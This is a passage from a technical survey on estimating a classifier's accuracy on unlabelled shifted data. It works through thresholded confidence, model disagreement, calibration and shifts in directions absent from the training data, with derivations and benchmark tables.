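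With negative entropy, the three lowest-scoring inputs are G, I and J, and −0.75 is a suitable threshold. G and H swap places because H has only one likely alternative class, while G has two equally likely ones. Both thresholds fit the validation data perfectly, but the two estimates will differ if the target data contain many more inputs like H than like G.

In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) proved that ATC's estimate depends only on how the score ranks the inputs. For instance, squaring every confidence would also square the threshold, so the same inputs would fall below it. With two classes, the larger probability determines the smaller one, so confidence and negative entropy rank inputs identically and give the same estimate. With three or more classes, the two scores can rank inputs differently and give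 different estimates.

Maaz and colleagues recommend confidence after tests on three text datasets, but they used the datasets' own test splits, which involve little or no shift. Garg and colleagues usually got lower errors with negative entropy on shifted data, but not always. For example, on corrupted ImageNet images, after temperature scaling, estimates were off by 4.89 points with negative entropy and 2.53 with confidence.

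The ranking result also explains when temperature scaling matters. With two classes, scaling can't change the ranking, so it has no effect on ATC. With three, it can reverse the order of two inputs. For example, logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.75, and logits of 1, 0 and −10 give 0.73. At a temperature of 2, the confidences become 0.55 and 0.62, so the second input ranks higher.

Later estimators apply ATC's thresholding to other scores. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models and scores the classifier against these combined predictions in place of the missing labels. Because the combined predictions are imperfect, the method fits a threshold to the scores on source data, as ATC does. Each score then only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

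### The balance condition

ATC in effect labels every prediction above the threshold "right" and every prediction below it "wrong". It makes two kinds of mistake, since some predictions above the threshold are wrong and some below it are right. Write the estimate and the true target accuracy as

$$\text{ATC}=P_T(s\ge t,\ \text{right})+P_T(s\ge t,\ \text{wrong})$$

$$a_T=P_T(s\ge t,\ \text{right})+P_T(s<t,\ \text{right})$$

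Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{ATC}-a_T=P_T(s\ge t,\ \text{wrong})-P_T(s<t,\ \text{right})$$

So ATC is correct exactly when wrong predictions above the threshold are as common as right predictions below it. Step 3 ensures this balance on the validation data. In the table, with confidence as the score, D is wrong but above the threshold and H is right but below it, so the two mistakes cancel. Code in a repository of ISTI-CNR, an Italian research institute, searches for the balance directly by moving the threshold up through the sorted validation scores and keeping the value where the two counts are closest.

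Nothing ensures that, on the target data, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold equals the number of right predictions below it. Suppose the model gets 100 of the 550 target inputs above the threshold wrong and 100 of the 450 below it right. Its accuracy is 55%, as ATC estimates. If it instead gets 200 wrong above the threshold and 40 right below it, its accuracy is 39% and the estimate is 16 points too high.

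This condition is weaker than calibration because the confidence values need not be correct. Calibration requires accuracy to match confidence at every confidence level, while balance requires two totals to be equal. A two-class model whose confidences were all far too high, but in the right order, would give the same ATC estimate as a calibrated one, although its AC estimate would be wrong.

But calibration does not imply balance. Suppose a two-class model is perfectly calibrated on both distributions, with source confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Its source accuracy is 75%, so ATC sets the threshold at 0.625, leaving a quarter of the source confidences below it. If the target confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.6, the target accuracy is 55%. AC predicts this correctly, but ATC predicts 0% because all the target confidences are below the threshold.

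No one can check this balance without target labels. The target scores show how many inputs are above the threshold, but not how many of those the model got wrong. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the scores are the same whether the accuracy is 55% or 39%. This is a case of the general identifiability problem in which the only unknown is the difference between the number of errors above the threshold and the number of correct predictions below it.

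A single threshold can also give a wrong accuracy estimate when class proportions change. Li and colleagues point out that models trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when predicting common classes and underconfident when predicting rare ones. Wrong predictions of common classes then fall above the threshold and correct predictions of rare classes below it, and these errors cancel out only while the class proportions stay the same. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate threshold for each predicted class.

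Class-specific ATC was tested on imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with corrupted test images, and on photographs of skin lesions from seven outside collections. It lowered ATC's MAE from 4.38 to 3.50 points. With temperature scaling applied first, also separately for each class, the MAE fell from 4.45 to 2.93. The error remained large under an extreme change in class proportions. When the target contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, the class-specific versions of ATC and similar estimators lowered the MAE only from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

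### A shift on which ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues analyse a simple task in which the balance provably holds under a shift. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and each example has two features. The reliable feature always has the same sign as the label, and its size is uniformly distributed between two positive limits. The spurious feature is also +1 or −1, but it matches the label in only some examples, and that share changes between source and target. Similarly, an image classifier might rely on the background if most cows in its training photographs stood on grass.

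The classifier predicts the sign of a weighted sum of the two features, with weights $w_{\text{inv}}$ and $w_{\text{sp}}$. The margin is the absolute value of this sum, and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$. Because confidence rises with the margin, a threshold on the margin is equivalent to a threshold on the confidence. The reliable feature alone would classify everything correctly, but linear classifiers trained on limited data usually give the spurious feature some weight.

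Let the reliable feature's size $m$ be uniform on [1, 5] with weight 1, and let the spurious feature have weight 3. Measure the total in the direction of the true label, so that a positive total means a right prediction:

- If the spurious feature matches the label, the total is $m+3$. This lies between 4 and 8, so the prediction is always right.
- If the spurious feature misleads, the total is $m-3$. This lies between −2 and 2, so the prediction is wrong whenever $m$ is below 3, which is half the time.

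Suppose the spurious feature misleads in 10% of source examples. The error rate is 5%, so ATC sets its threshold so that 5% of the examples fall below it. Examples with a matching feature have margins of at least 4. Misleading examples have margins of $|m-3|$, spread evenly between 0 and 2, so half of them, or 5% of all examples, are below 1. The fitted threshold is therefore a margin of 1, or a confidence of 0.73.

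The threshold doesn't separate correct predictions from mistakes. The model is wrong on examples with $m$ between 1 and 2, which fall above the threshold, and right on examples with $m$ between 3 and 4, which fall below it. Each range contains a quarter of the misleading examples, so the two errors cancel in the accuracy estimate.

If the spurious feature misleads in half of the target examples, the classifier still misclassifies half of those examples, and half still fall below the threshold. The true error and the estimated error both rise to 25%. The two errors are equal for any share of misleading examples, because the shift changes only the sizes of the two groups and not the distribution of $m$ within them.

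Garg and colleagues use the same argument for any classifier with a positive weight on the reliable feature. When the spurious weight is also positive, the classifier makes mistakes only on misleading examples, and the margins of those mistakes are smaller than any margin in the matching group, so the threshold must fall below all the matching examples. When the spurious weight is negative, the same argument applies with the groups reversed.

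With a finite validation set, the estimate is only approximately right. Garg and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(8/\delta)}{n\,c}}$$

where $n$ is the number of validation examples and $c$ is the share of them, on average, in the group that contains the mistakes. With 10,000 examples, of which 10% mislead, this allows an error of about seven points at 95% probability. A strong spurious correlation makes the limit looser, because the validation set then contains few examples from which to learn the threshold.

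### Breaking the balance

The proof requires the distribution of the reliable feature to stay the same. Suppose the feature's size shrinks from [1, 5] to [1, 3] on the target distribution. For misleading examples, the total $m-3$ now lies between −2 and 0, so they are all wrong with probability 1. Their margins $|m-3|$ are spread evenly between 0 and 2, as before. Half are below the threshold of 1, so ATC's estimate is still that half of these examples are wrong.

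The right predictions below the threshold, which had $m$ between 3 and 4, no longer exist, so they can't offset the wrong predictions above it. Those wrong predictions, with $m$ between 1 and 2, now make up half of the misleading examples. ATC therefore underestimates the error by half the share of misleading examples.

The table compares the estimators on this task, using exact averages rather than samples. The first row is the source distribution.

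| Misleading share and range of $m$ | True accuracy (%) | ATC (%) | AC (%) | DoC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, [1, 5] | 95 | 95 | 96.8 | 95 |
| 50%, [1, 5] | 75 | 75 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| 90%, [1, 5] | 55 | 55 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| 50%, [1, 3] | 50 | 75 | 85.5 | 83.7 |

AC and DoC overestimate accuracy on all three target distributions because the classifier is overconfident on misleading examples. ATC is exact until the range shrinks, and then its estimate is 25 points too high. It gives the same estimate in the second and fourth rows.

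A change in the range of $m$ can make ATC overestimate or underestimate accuracy, or it can leave the estimate exact. If $m$ were uniform on [1, 4], two thirds of the misleading examples would be wrong and two thirds would be below the threshold, so ATC would still be exact. If $m$ were uniform on [2, 5], only a third would be wrong but two thirds would be below the threshold, so ATC would underestimate the accuracy.

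Zang and colleagues say that AC and ATC require covariate shift. This example shows that covariate shift is not enough for ATC. Covariate shift holds here because the sign of the reliable feature determines the label before and after the change. Every target input could also have occurred in the source data, so importance weighting on the two features would give the right answer. But the classifier's confidence combines the features into one number, and ATC cannot recover them from it.

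### New subpopulations

ATC's estimates are also less accurate on real images of unfamiliar subpopulations. On the BREEDS task Living-17, ATC with negative entropy had an MAE of 4.21 points when the target images came from familiar subpopulations and 11.39 when they came from new ones. These figures are for a DenseNet network after temperature scaling, averaged over four training runs.

Garg and colleagues also used BREEDS to test whether labelled examples of other shifts could correct DoC. They took target sets with the same subpopulations as the source, including corrupted and re-collected images, and fitted a line from DoC's estimates to the true accuracies. They then applied the line to target sets with new subpopulations. On Living-17, the correction reduced DoC's MAE from 24.41 points to 13.26. ATC had an MAE of 10.22 without any correction or labelled target data.

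The paper's appendix reports all four BREEDS tasks, with slightly different figures for Living-17:

| MAE on new subpopulations (points) | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Nonliving-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 8.01 | 10.21 | 10.07 | 19.37 |
| DoC with fitted line | 8.63 | 12.28 | 13.65 | 18.13 |
| DoC | 22.18 | 24.71 | 24.32 | 29.91 |

The fitted line removed between 39% and 61% of DoC's error, so a correction learned on one kind of shift can help substantially on another, but errors of 9 to 18 points remained. ATC did better than the corrected DoC on three tasks, though only slightly on Entity-13, and worse on Nonliving-26. Garg and colleagues' statement that ATC continued to outperform the corrected DoC is therefore too strong, although ATC did nearly as well or better without labels from any shifted data.

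Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, give a likely reason why the correction fell short: their model's confidence fell much less on unfamiliar animals than on corrupted images. They trained a ResNet-50 on Living-17 and compared familiar and new subpopulations. Accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, but mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. When they corrupted the familiar images enough to cause the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by an average of 19.0 points, compared with 8.9 for the new subpopulations.

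A line fitted on corrupted images would therefore have the wrong slope. In Su and colleagues' data, accuracy falls about 1.7 points for each one-point drop in confidence under corruption, but about 3.6 points on new subpopulations. Uncorrected DoC would estimate an accuracy of about 80% on the new subpopulations, 23 points too high. Multiplying the confidence drop by 1.7 would lower the estimate to about 74%, still 17 points too high. In this rough calculation, as in Garg and colleagues' result, the correction reduces the error but leaves a large part of it.

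ATC needs no slope, but it does need wrong predictions to have low scores. A randomly chosen right prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 92.8% of the time on familiar subpopulations, but only 74.8% of the time on new ones. On Living-17 and two similar benchmarks, only 12 to 16% of new images fell below a threshold set so that 5% of familiar images did. ATC's threshold would be somewhat higher, because the source error was 10.8%, but 43% of the new images would have to fall below it for ATC's estimate to be correct.

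The worst cases were broad classes with few subpopulations in training. On a larger task with 25 classes, the training data for Su and colleagues' ResNet-50 included three kinds of big cat. The model correctly classified 96.0% of new photographs of those kinds, but only 5.3% of photographs of other big cats, where its calibration error was 80.6 points. For dogs, which had 117 kinds in training, accuracy fell only from 98.7% on those kinds to 96.0% on others.

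The balance condition explains why such a collapse is so damaging to ATC. Only correct predictions below the threshold can offset wrong ones above it. Their share of all predictions can't exceed the model's accuracy, so among the unfamiliar big cats they could offset at most 5.3 points. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (2023) reports that earlier estimators often underestimate the true error, sometimes by a large margin, and links this to a gap between the predicted and true class frequencies. A model that assigns nearly every unfamiliar big cat to some other class creates such a gap.

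*Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes adding a distance check to ATC to flag inputs whose confidence should not be trusted. The check can help only if unfamiliar inputs lie far from familiar ones in the space where it measures distance. Su and colleagues measured how far each image's features lay from the nearest class centre and found that the new Living-17 subpopulations looked slightly less novel than the familiar ones. They suggest that a network trained only on broad classes learns to ignore the differences between subpopulations. Features from a network pretrained on ImageNet's finer classes worked better on the 25-class task. With these features, the distance was larger for the new image in 75% of pairs of new and familiar images, compared with 45% for the network trained from scratch.

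## Disagreement between separately trained models

Average confidence (AC) and Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) both depend on the scores of a single model. Another group of estimators ignores scores and compares the predicted classes of two or more models trained for the same task. The disagreement rate of two models $h$ and $h'$ is the share of target inputs on which they predict different classes:

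$$\text{Dis}(h,h')=P_T\big(h(x)\neq h'(x)\big)$$

Two models can't both be right on an input where they differ, so frequent disagreement proves that there are mistakes. But models that rarely disagree aren't necessarily accurate, because they may be making the same mistakes. If each model has an error rate of 20%, the disagreement rate is 0% when they make identical mistakes and 40% when they never err on the same input.

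### From separate training sets to separate random seeds

Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation* (2004), trained two models on separate halves of the labelled data and counted their disagreements on unlabelled data. They worked with two classes. Let $e_x$ be the chance that a newly trained model is wrong on input $x$. Two independently trained models disagree on $x$ when exactly one of them is wrong, which has probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$. Let $d$ be the average of this over all inputs, and $e$ the average error. Since the average of $e_x^2$ is at least $e^2$, it follows that $d\le 2e(1-e)$, or

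$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}\;\le\; e\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 18% therefore puts the error between 10% and 90%. Madani and colleagues used the lower limit as their estimate and warned that it can be far too low when mistakes are frequent and correlated. In the extreme case, a learning algorithm always produces a model that gives the same answer for every input, so two of its models never disagree, however often they are wrong.

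They tested the idea on eight tasks with support vector machine classifiers. When the training data were a random sample, the estimate was too low on every task, even after they raised it to the training error wherever that was higher. The estimate was better when an algorithm picked the most informative examples for training. Those examples tend to be hard, so cross-validation, which tests on held-out training data, overestimated the error on ordinary inputs. This was a distribution shift from hard inputs to easier ones, where overconfidence is less of a danger.

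In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied classifiers that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell animals from objects in CIFAR-10 after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The network then classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and classified other animals largely as before. Its predictions resembled a fresh random draw of labels, including the noise. If this holds generally, a second network's predictions can replace the missing labels, and two networks should disagree with each other about as often as either disagrees with those labels.

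Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured that two classifiers of the same type, trained on independent samples, agree on test examples about as often as each is correct. They proved this for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. They warned that the property holds only on the training distribution and is less helpful for estimating errors elsewhere.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two networks don't need separate training data. Networks that see the same examples, but start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order, also disagree nearly as often as they err. Jiang and colleagues named the pattern the Generalization Disagreement Equality (GDE). It holds if, on average over random training runs,

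$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Dis}(h,h')\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[P_T(h(x)\neq y)\big]$$

They trained 100 ResNet-18 networks in each of four ways, on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and tested them on new images from the same distribution. All figures are percentages.

| What differs between networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
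| Training data and starting weights | 33.6 | 34.8 | 67.9 | 69.5 |
| Training data only | 34.1 | 35.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7 | 30.7 | 68.1 | 59.5 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5 | 30.2 | 67.9 | 58.8 |

The error is nearly the same in every row, but the disagreement varies. Even without distribution shift, disagreement between networks that share their training data underestimates the error by about three points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100.

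These are averages over many networks, but one pair is often enough for a rough estimate. In a test on CIFAR-10, the disagreement of a single pair differed from the error by about 11% in relative terms. Averaging four pairs reduced the difference to about 3%.

### Why calibration implies GDE

Jiang and colleagues explain GDE by the calibration of an ensemble. Imagine all the models that a training procedure could produce, each with one vote, and let $q_k(x)$ be the share that votes for class $k$ on input $x$. The ensemble has class-wise calibration if, for every class $k$ and every share $q$,

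$$P\big(y=k \mid q_k(x)=q\big)=q$$

For instance, among inputs on which 90% of the models vote "cat", 90% must be cats. Unlike the usual calibration of a single model, this condition covers every class, not just the predicted one, and uses votes instead of softmax probabilities.

The proof for two classes is short. Take all the inputs on which a share $q$ of the models votes for class 1, and draw two models at random.

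- They disagree if one votes for class 1 and the other for class 0. The probability is $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$.
- By calibration, a share $q$ of these inputs belongs to class 1, and a random model is wrong on them with probability $1-q$. The remaining $1-q$ belong to class 0, and a random model is wrong on them with probability $q$. The total error is again $2q(1-q)$.

The disagreement rate and the error rate of a randomly chosen model are equal at every $q$, so they are equal on average. With $q=0.9$, both are 18%. The majority vote is wrong on only 10% of these inputs, so GDE predicts the accuracy of a typical member, not of the ensemble.

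With more classes, both rates become the average of $\sum_k q_k(1-q_k)$. Jiang and colleagues also show that calibration only needs to hold for all classes pooled together, not for each one.

The theorem covers any training procedure and any target distribution, provided that the ensemble is calibrated on the target. Without calibration, disagreement can underestimate error. If 90% of the models vote for class 1 on a set of target inputs, but only half of those inputs belong to class 1, two randomly chosen models disagree 18% of the time, while a randomly chosen model is wrong with probability $0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5$, or 50%.

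More generally, if the inputs belong to class 1 with probability $p$, then

$$\text{error}-\text{disagreement}=(q-p)(2q-1)$$

When class 1 has the majority, disagreement underestimates the error whenever $q$ exceeds $p$, that is, whenever the votes are overconfident. AC has the same weakness. At $q=0.9$, the disagreement rate is 18%, and the error ranges from 10% when $p=1$ to 90% when $p=0$, the full range that Madani and colleagues' limits allow for that rate.

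GDE can also hold without calibration, because calibration errors in opposite directions can cancel. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, 10% of the models predict class 0 on half the inputs, and 20% do on the other half. The disagreement rates are 18% and 32%, which average 25%. If the true frequencies of class 0 in the two halves are 25% and 0%, the error rates are 30% and 20%, which also average 25%. GDE is therefore a weaker requirement than calibration, as is ATC's balance condition.

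### How shared mistakes hide errors

Another way to see the problem is to count the mistakes that two models have in common. With two classes, the models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right. If their error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$ of the inputs, then

$$d=e_1+e_2-2e_{12}$$

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), state this identity in terms of agreement, which is $1-d$. For two models with 40% error each, it gives:

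| Mistakes | Both wrong (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 48 |
| Half of each model's mistakes shared | 20 | 40 |
| All shared | 40 | 0 |

Disagreement equals the error only in the middle row, where the models share half their mistakes. The same condition applies at any error rate, since setting $d=e_1=e_2$ gives $e_{12}=e_1/2$. If two models with 5% error made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only 0.25% of inputs, and they would disagree on 9.5%, nearly twice the error. GDE on familiar data therefore already depends on the models sharing far more mistakes than they would by chance. If a shift makes them share even more, disagreement falls below the error.

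Platanios and colleagues show that independent mistakes would make the error rates solvable from unlabelled data. Three classifiers have three unknown error rates and three pairwise disagreement rates, and the solution for the first classifier is

$$(1-2e_1)^2=\frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{13})}{1-2d_{23}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the disagreement between classifiers $i$ and $j$. The solution also requires each classifier to be better than chance, because replacing every error rate $e$ by $1-e$ leaves the disagreements unchanged. If three classifiers each have an error of 40% and their errors are independent, each pair disagrees on 48% of inputs, and the formula correctly gives 40%. But if any two of them make half their mistakes on the same inputs, each pair disagrees on only 40% of inputs, and the formula gives an error of about 28%.

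Since classifiers' mistakes are rarely independent, Platanios and colleagues also propose choosing the error rates that fit the observed agreement with the least dependence between mistakes. On two real datasets, this produced estimates within a few points of the true error rates. One dataset came from a system that classifies noun phrases. Some of its classifiers use the spelling of the phrase and others use the words around it, which makes shared mistakes less likely. If classifiers always agree, however, the solution with the least dependence is an error rate of zero, even if they are all wrong together.

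Separately trained networks can be wrong on the same examples for several reasons. One is shared training data, which lowered disagreement on CIFAR-100 from 69.5% to 58.8% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Another is reliance on the same spurious feature. Garg and colleagues' task, discussed earlier, has a reliable feature of size $m$ and a spurious feature that misleads in half of the target examples. Suppose one model gives the spurious feature 3 times the weight of the reliable one, and another gives it 3.5 times. If $m$ is uniform on [1, 5], their error rates are 25% and 31.25%, and they disagree on 6.25% of examples. If $m$ is instead uniform on [1, 3], both models are wrong on every misleading example, so their error rates rise to 50% and their disagreement falls to zero.

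Starting from the same pretrained network can have a similar effect. Developers often take a network already trained on a large dataset such as ImageNet and train it further on their own data. Two networks made this way may start with identical features and differ only in their final layer.

### Pretrained networks on PACS

For their tests under distribution shift, Jiang and colleagues used PACS, a dataset that depicts the same seven classes in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on one style and tested them on all four. Both networks in a pair were trained on the same images, but in a different order and with different random alterations. In the pairs pretrained on ImageNet, only the final layer's starting weights differed. The table gives the pretrained networks' results on the twelve shifts from one style to another.

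| Source → target | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Art → photo | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Cartoon → photo | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Cartoon → art | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Cartoon → sketch | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Sketch → cartoon | 30.6 | 25.6 |
| Art → cartoon | 32.3 | 25.2 |
| Photo → art | 33.2 | 26.5 |
| Art → sketch | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Sketch → art | 51.9 | 41.4 |
| Sketch → photo | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| Photo → cartoon | 67.2 | 21.0 |
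| Photo → sketch | 71.8 | 25.0 |

Jiang and colleagues say GDE approximately holds on all but the last three shifts. On the other nine, the MAE is about four points, which is good for a method that uses no labels or scores. Over all twelve, the MAE is 12.6 points, and disagreement is lower than the error on eleven.

The failures are also on three of the four shifts where the networks are least accurate. For networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, disagreement suggests 79% accuracy, but the true accuracy is 33%. The networks disagree less on this shift than on the one from cartoons to art, where their accuracy is 74%, so disagreement can't even be used to tell which shift is harder.

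With seven classes, two networks that are both wrong can still disagree, so their errors go undetected only when they choose the same wrong class. The photo-trained networks do this on at least 46% of the cartoons, because they agree on 79% and can both be right on at most 33%.

The shared starting weights probably explain part of this. On the same shift, networks that started from random weights had an error of 72.9%, about six points higher, but their disagreement was 44.3%, more than twice as high. Random starts did not help on the shift from photographs to sketches, however, where the error was 78.2% and the disagreement was only 23.9%.

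Avoiding pretraining is not a general remedy either. When the networks started from random weights, disagreement underestimated the error by at least ten points on all nine shifts from photographs, art and cartoons. Pretraining brought the gap below ten points on seven of those nine. This surprised Jiang and colleagues, who had expected pretraining to make both networks rely on the same features and therefore disagree too rarely. Pretraining also makes the networks more accurate, so there are fewer mistakes they could share.

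Some later estimators use even less variety. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, estimates the accuracy of networks that classify each node of a graph partly from its neighbours' features. The method runs a single frozen model several times, with small changes to the node features and edges, and measures how often the runs agree. Its accuracy estimate is the lower of this agreement rate and the ATC estimate.

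On amazon-ratings, a graph with five classes, the combined estimate was 81% under a simulated covariate shift, but the true accuracy was 38%. The method takes the lower of its two estimates, so the runs must have agreed at least 81% of the time. All the runs used the same weights, so the result is little evidence about separately trained models. But it does show that taking the lower of two estimates still gives a large overestimate when both are far too high.

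### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration argument is circular. GDE is meant to estimate error without target labels, but the proof requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the target. Checking that calibration requires target labels, which could be used to measure the error directly.

They also give a simpler proof that shows how close the condition is to the conclusion. The expected disagreement rate is the error that a random member would have if the true labels were distributed like the ensemble's votes, so it is the ensemble's prediction of its own error. If the ensemble is calibrated, the labels do follow the votes in the required sense, which gives GDE almost immediately. The same argument works for a single network, with its softmax probabilities in place of the votes. In this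 respect, disagreement is another measure of a model's confidence, though an ensemble may be better calibrated than any of its members.

Jiang and colleagues allow for imperfect calibration. They prove that the gap between expected error and expected disagreement can't exceed the class-aggregated calibration error, which adds up the mismatch between votes and labels over all classes and vote shares. On CIFAR-10 this limit was between 0.04 and 0.10, and the actual gaps were 0.01 to 0.03. For the pretrained networks shifted from photographs to cartoons, the limit was 1.07, which is uninformative because two rates can never differ by more than 1. Even when the limit is informative, computing it requires target labels.

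Assuming that calibration stays the same on new data would remove the need for labels. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the ensemble on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downsized ImageNet images of the same ten classes. They first measured calibration on the inputs where the networks disagreed least, then measured it again as they added inputs with more disagreement. On both datasets, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, so the assumption is weakest on the inputs where an error estimate matters most.

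Yet the same experiment gave some support for using disagreement to predict error. As Kirsch and Gal included inputs with more disagreement, the test error rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between the two levelled off instead of growing with the calibration error. They checked that this was not simply due to a shortage of inputs with high disagreement. They conclude that ensembles' mistakes follow a real pattern, but that the proposed calibration measures don't explain it.

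After seeing a preprint of the objection, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They concede that they have no theory of when to expect good calibration, and that checking it with labelled test data would defeat the purpose of the method. They suggest that it may be safe to assume good calibration when the new data come from the training distribution. This is close to the limit Nakkiran and Bansal set in 2020.

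The objection removes the guarantee, but disagreement may still be a useful estimate. The near-linear relation alone is not enough to rely on. Kirsch and Gal's stages are growing subsets of the same data, so neighbouring points on the line share most of their inputs, and a steady gap within one dataset need not carry over to another. On the PACS shifts, the gap for pretrained networks ranges from about −1 to 47 points. A correction must use other information, such as the lines that agreement-on-the-line fits across many models.

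## Shifts in directions the training data never covered

Confidence, thresholds and ensemble votes all come from the outputs of trained models. Yu and colleagues use a linear model to show that these outputs can carry no information about an orthogonal shift, in which the target inputs vary in directions that no training input did. Under this shift, accuracy can fall from perfect to little better than guessing while the distribution of the model's confidence stays exactly the same.

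### Span and projection

An input with $d$ numerical features is a point in $d$-dimensional space. The training span is the set of points one can reach by scaling the training inputs and adding them up. For example, the span of the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0) is the plane of all points whose third feature is zero. The point (2, 3, 4) lies outside this plane. Its projection is the nearest point on the plane, (2, 3, 0). The remainder, (0, 0, 4), is orthogonal to the plane, meaning at right angles to every training input.

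A direction can be missing from the span of the training data even if every feature varies. Suppose two thermometers on a machine always give the same reading during training. The readings vary, but their difference is always zero, so a model can't learn from them what a difference would mean. If one thermometer breaks after deployment, the readings start to differ, and the inputs move in the missing direction. Directions are also missing whenever there are fewer training examples than features, since 500 examples span at most 500 dimensions.

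### What a linear model leaves out

Yu and colleagues consider a model that predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of the features, $x\cdot\theta$. They assume that the same true weights, $\theta_\star$, give the right answer without noise on both source and target, so the shift is a pure covariate shift. When there are more features than training examples, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, because adding a vector orthogonal to the span of the training inputs doesn't change any training prediction. Yu and colleagues study the shortest weight vector that fits, the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution when it starts from zero weights, because every update is a weighted sum of training inputs and so stays inside their span.

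Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the training span. The true weights split into a part inside the span, $P\theta_\star$, and an orthogonal part, $(I-P)\theta_\star$. The training labels depend only on the first part, so every perfect fit contains it, and the shortest one contains nothing else:

$$\hat\theta = P\theta_\star$$

Now stack $m$ target inputs as the rows of a matrix $\tilde X$. The right answers are $\tilde X\theta_\star$, so the model's outputs and its mean squared error are

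$$\text{outputs}=\tilde X P\theta_\star,\qquad \text{error}=\frac{1}{m}\big\|\tilde X(I-P)\theta_\star\big\|^2$$

The error depends only on the part of the true rule that the model never learned. If that part were different, the error would change but the model's outputs would not, because they depend only on the part it did learn.

Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 1,500 features. The first 1,000 vary in both the training and target distributions, while the last 500 are zero in training and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in the target distribution. The label is the sign of the sum of the first and last features. They fitted a linear classifier to 500 training examples. As $\sigma$ increased, the classifier's error on the target distribution rose, but its mean confidence did not change.

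This classifier makes mistakes even when $\sigma$ is zero, because 500 examples cannot span 1,000 directions. Labelled validation data from the source would reveal those mistakes but nothing about the last 500 features, which are zero in every source example.

### A two-feature example

We can calculate the effect exactly in an example with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Let the true label be the sign of $x_1+x_2$. In the source data, $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and $x_2$ is always zero. A linear classifier trained from zero weights puts no weight on $x_2$, so it predicts the sign of $x_1$ and is always right on this data. In the target data, $x_1$ has the same distribution, but $x_2$ is normal with standard deviation $s$ and independent of $x_1$.

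The classifier is wrong when $x_2$ has the opposite sign to $x_1$ and is larger in size. To find how often this happens, write $x_2=sz$, where $z$ is standard normal. The points $(x_1,z)$ scatter evenly in all directions around the origin, so the chance of landing in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by the full circle. The classifier's boundary is the line $x_1=0$ and the true boundary is the line $x_1+sz=0$. These lines cross at an angle of $\arctan(s)$, and the classifier is wrong in the two opposite wedges between them:

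$$\text{error}=\frac{2\arctan(s)}{2\pi}=\frac{\arctan(s)}{\pi}$$

The error is 0% at $s=0$, 14.8% at $s=0.5$, 25% at $s=1$ and 46.8% at $s=10$, and it approaches 50% as $s$ grows.

The classifier's confidence depends only on the size of $x_1$, which has the same distribution on source and target. If the weight on $x_1$ is 10, the mean confidence, and therefore AC's estimate, is 94.5% for every value of $s$. DoC and ATC both estimate the target accuracy as 100%, the same as the source accuracy, because neither the mean confidence nor the share of inputs above the threshold has changed. Recalibrating on source data or collecting more of it would not help, because $x_2$ is always zero there.

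Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, distinguish two conditions for a network to be right far from its training data. The architecture must be able to represent the true rule, and the training data must determine which representable rule is the true one. A linear classifier can represent the sign of $x_1+x_2$, so the example fails only the second condition, and a larger model would fail it too.

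### Ensembles in the same set-up

Yu and colleagues' derivation covers a single model, but the same reasoning extends to ensembles. Gradient updates stay inside the span of the training data, so the part of a model's weights orthogonal to that span keeps its starting value. Two models with the same starting weights therefore remain identical in that part. In the two-feature case, shuffling the training data or giving each model a different sample of source examples doesn't change this, because every source example has $x_2=0$.

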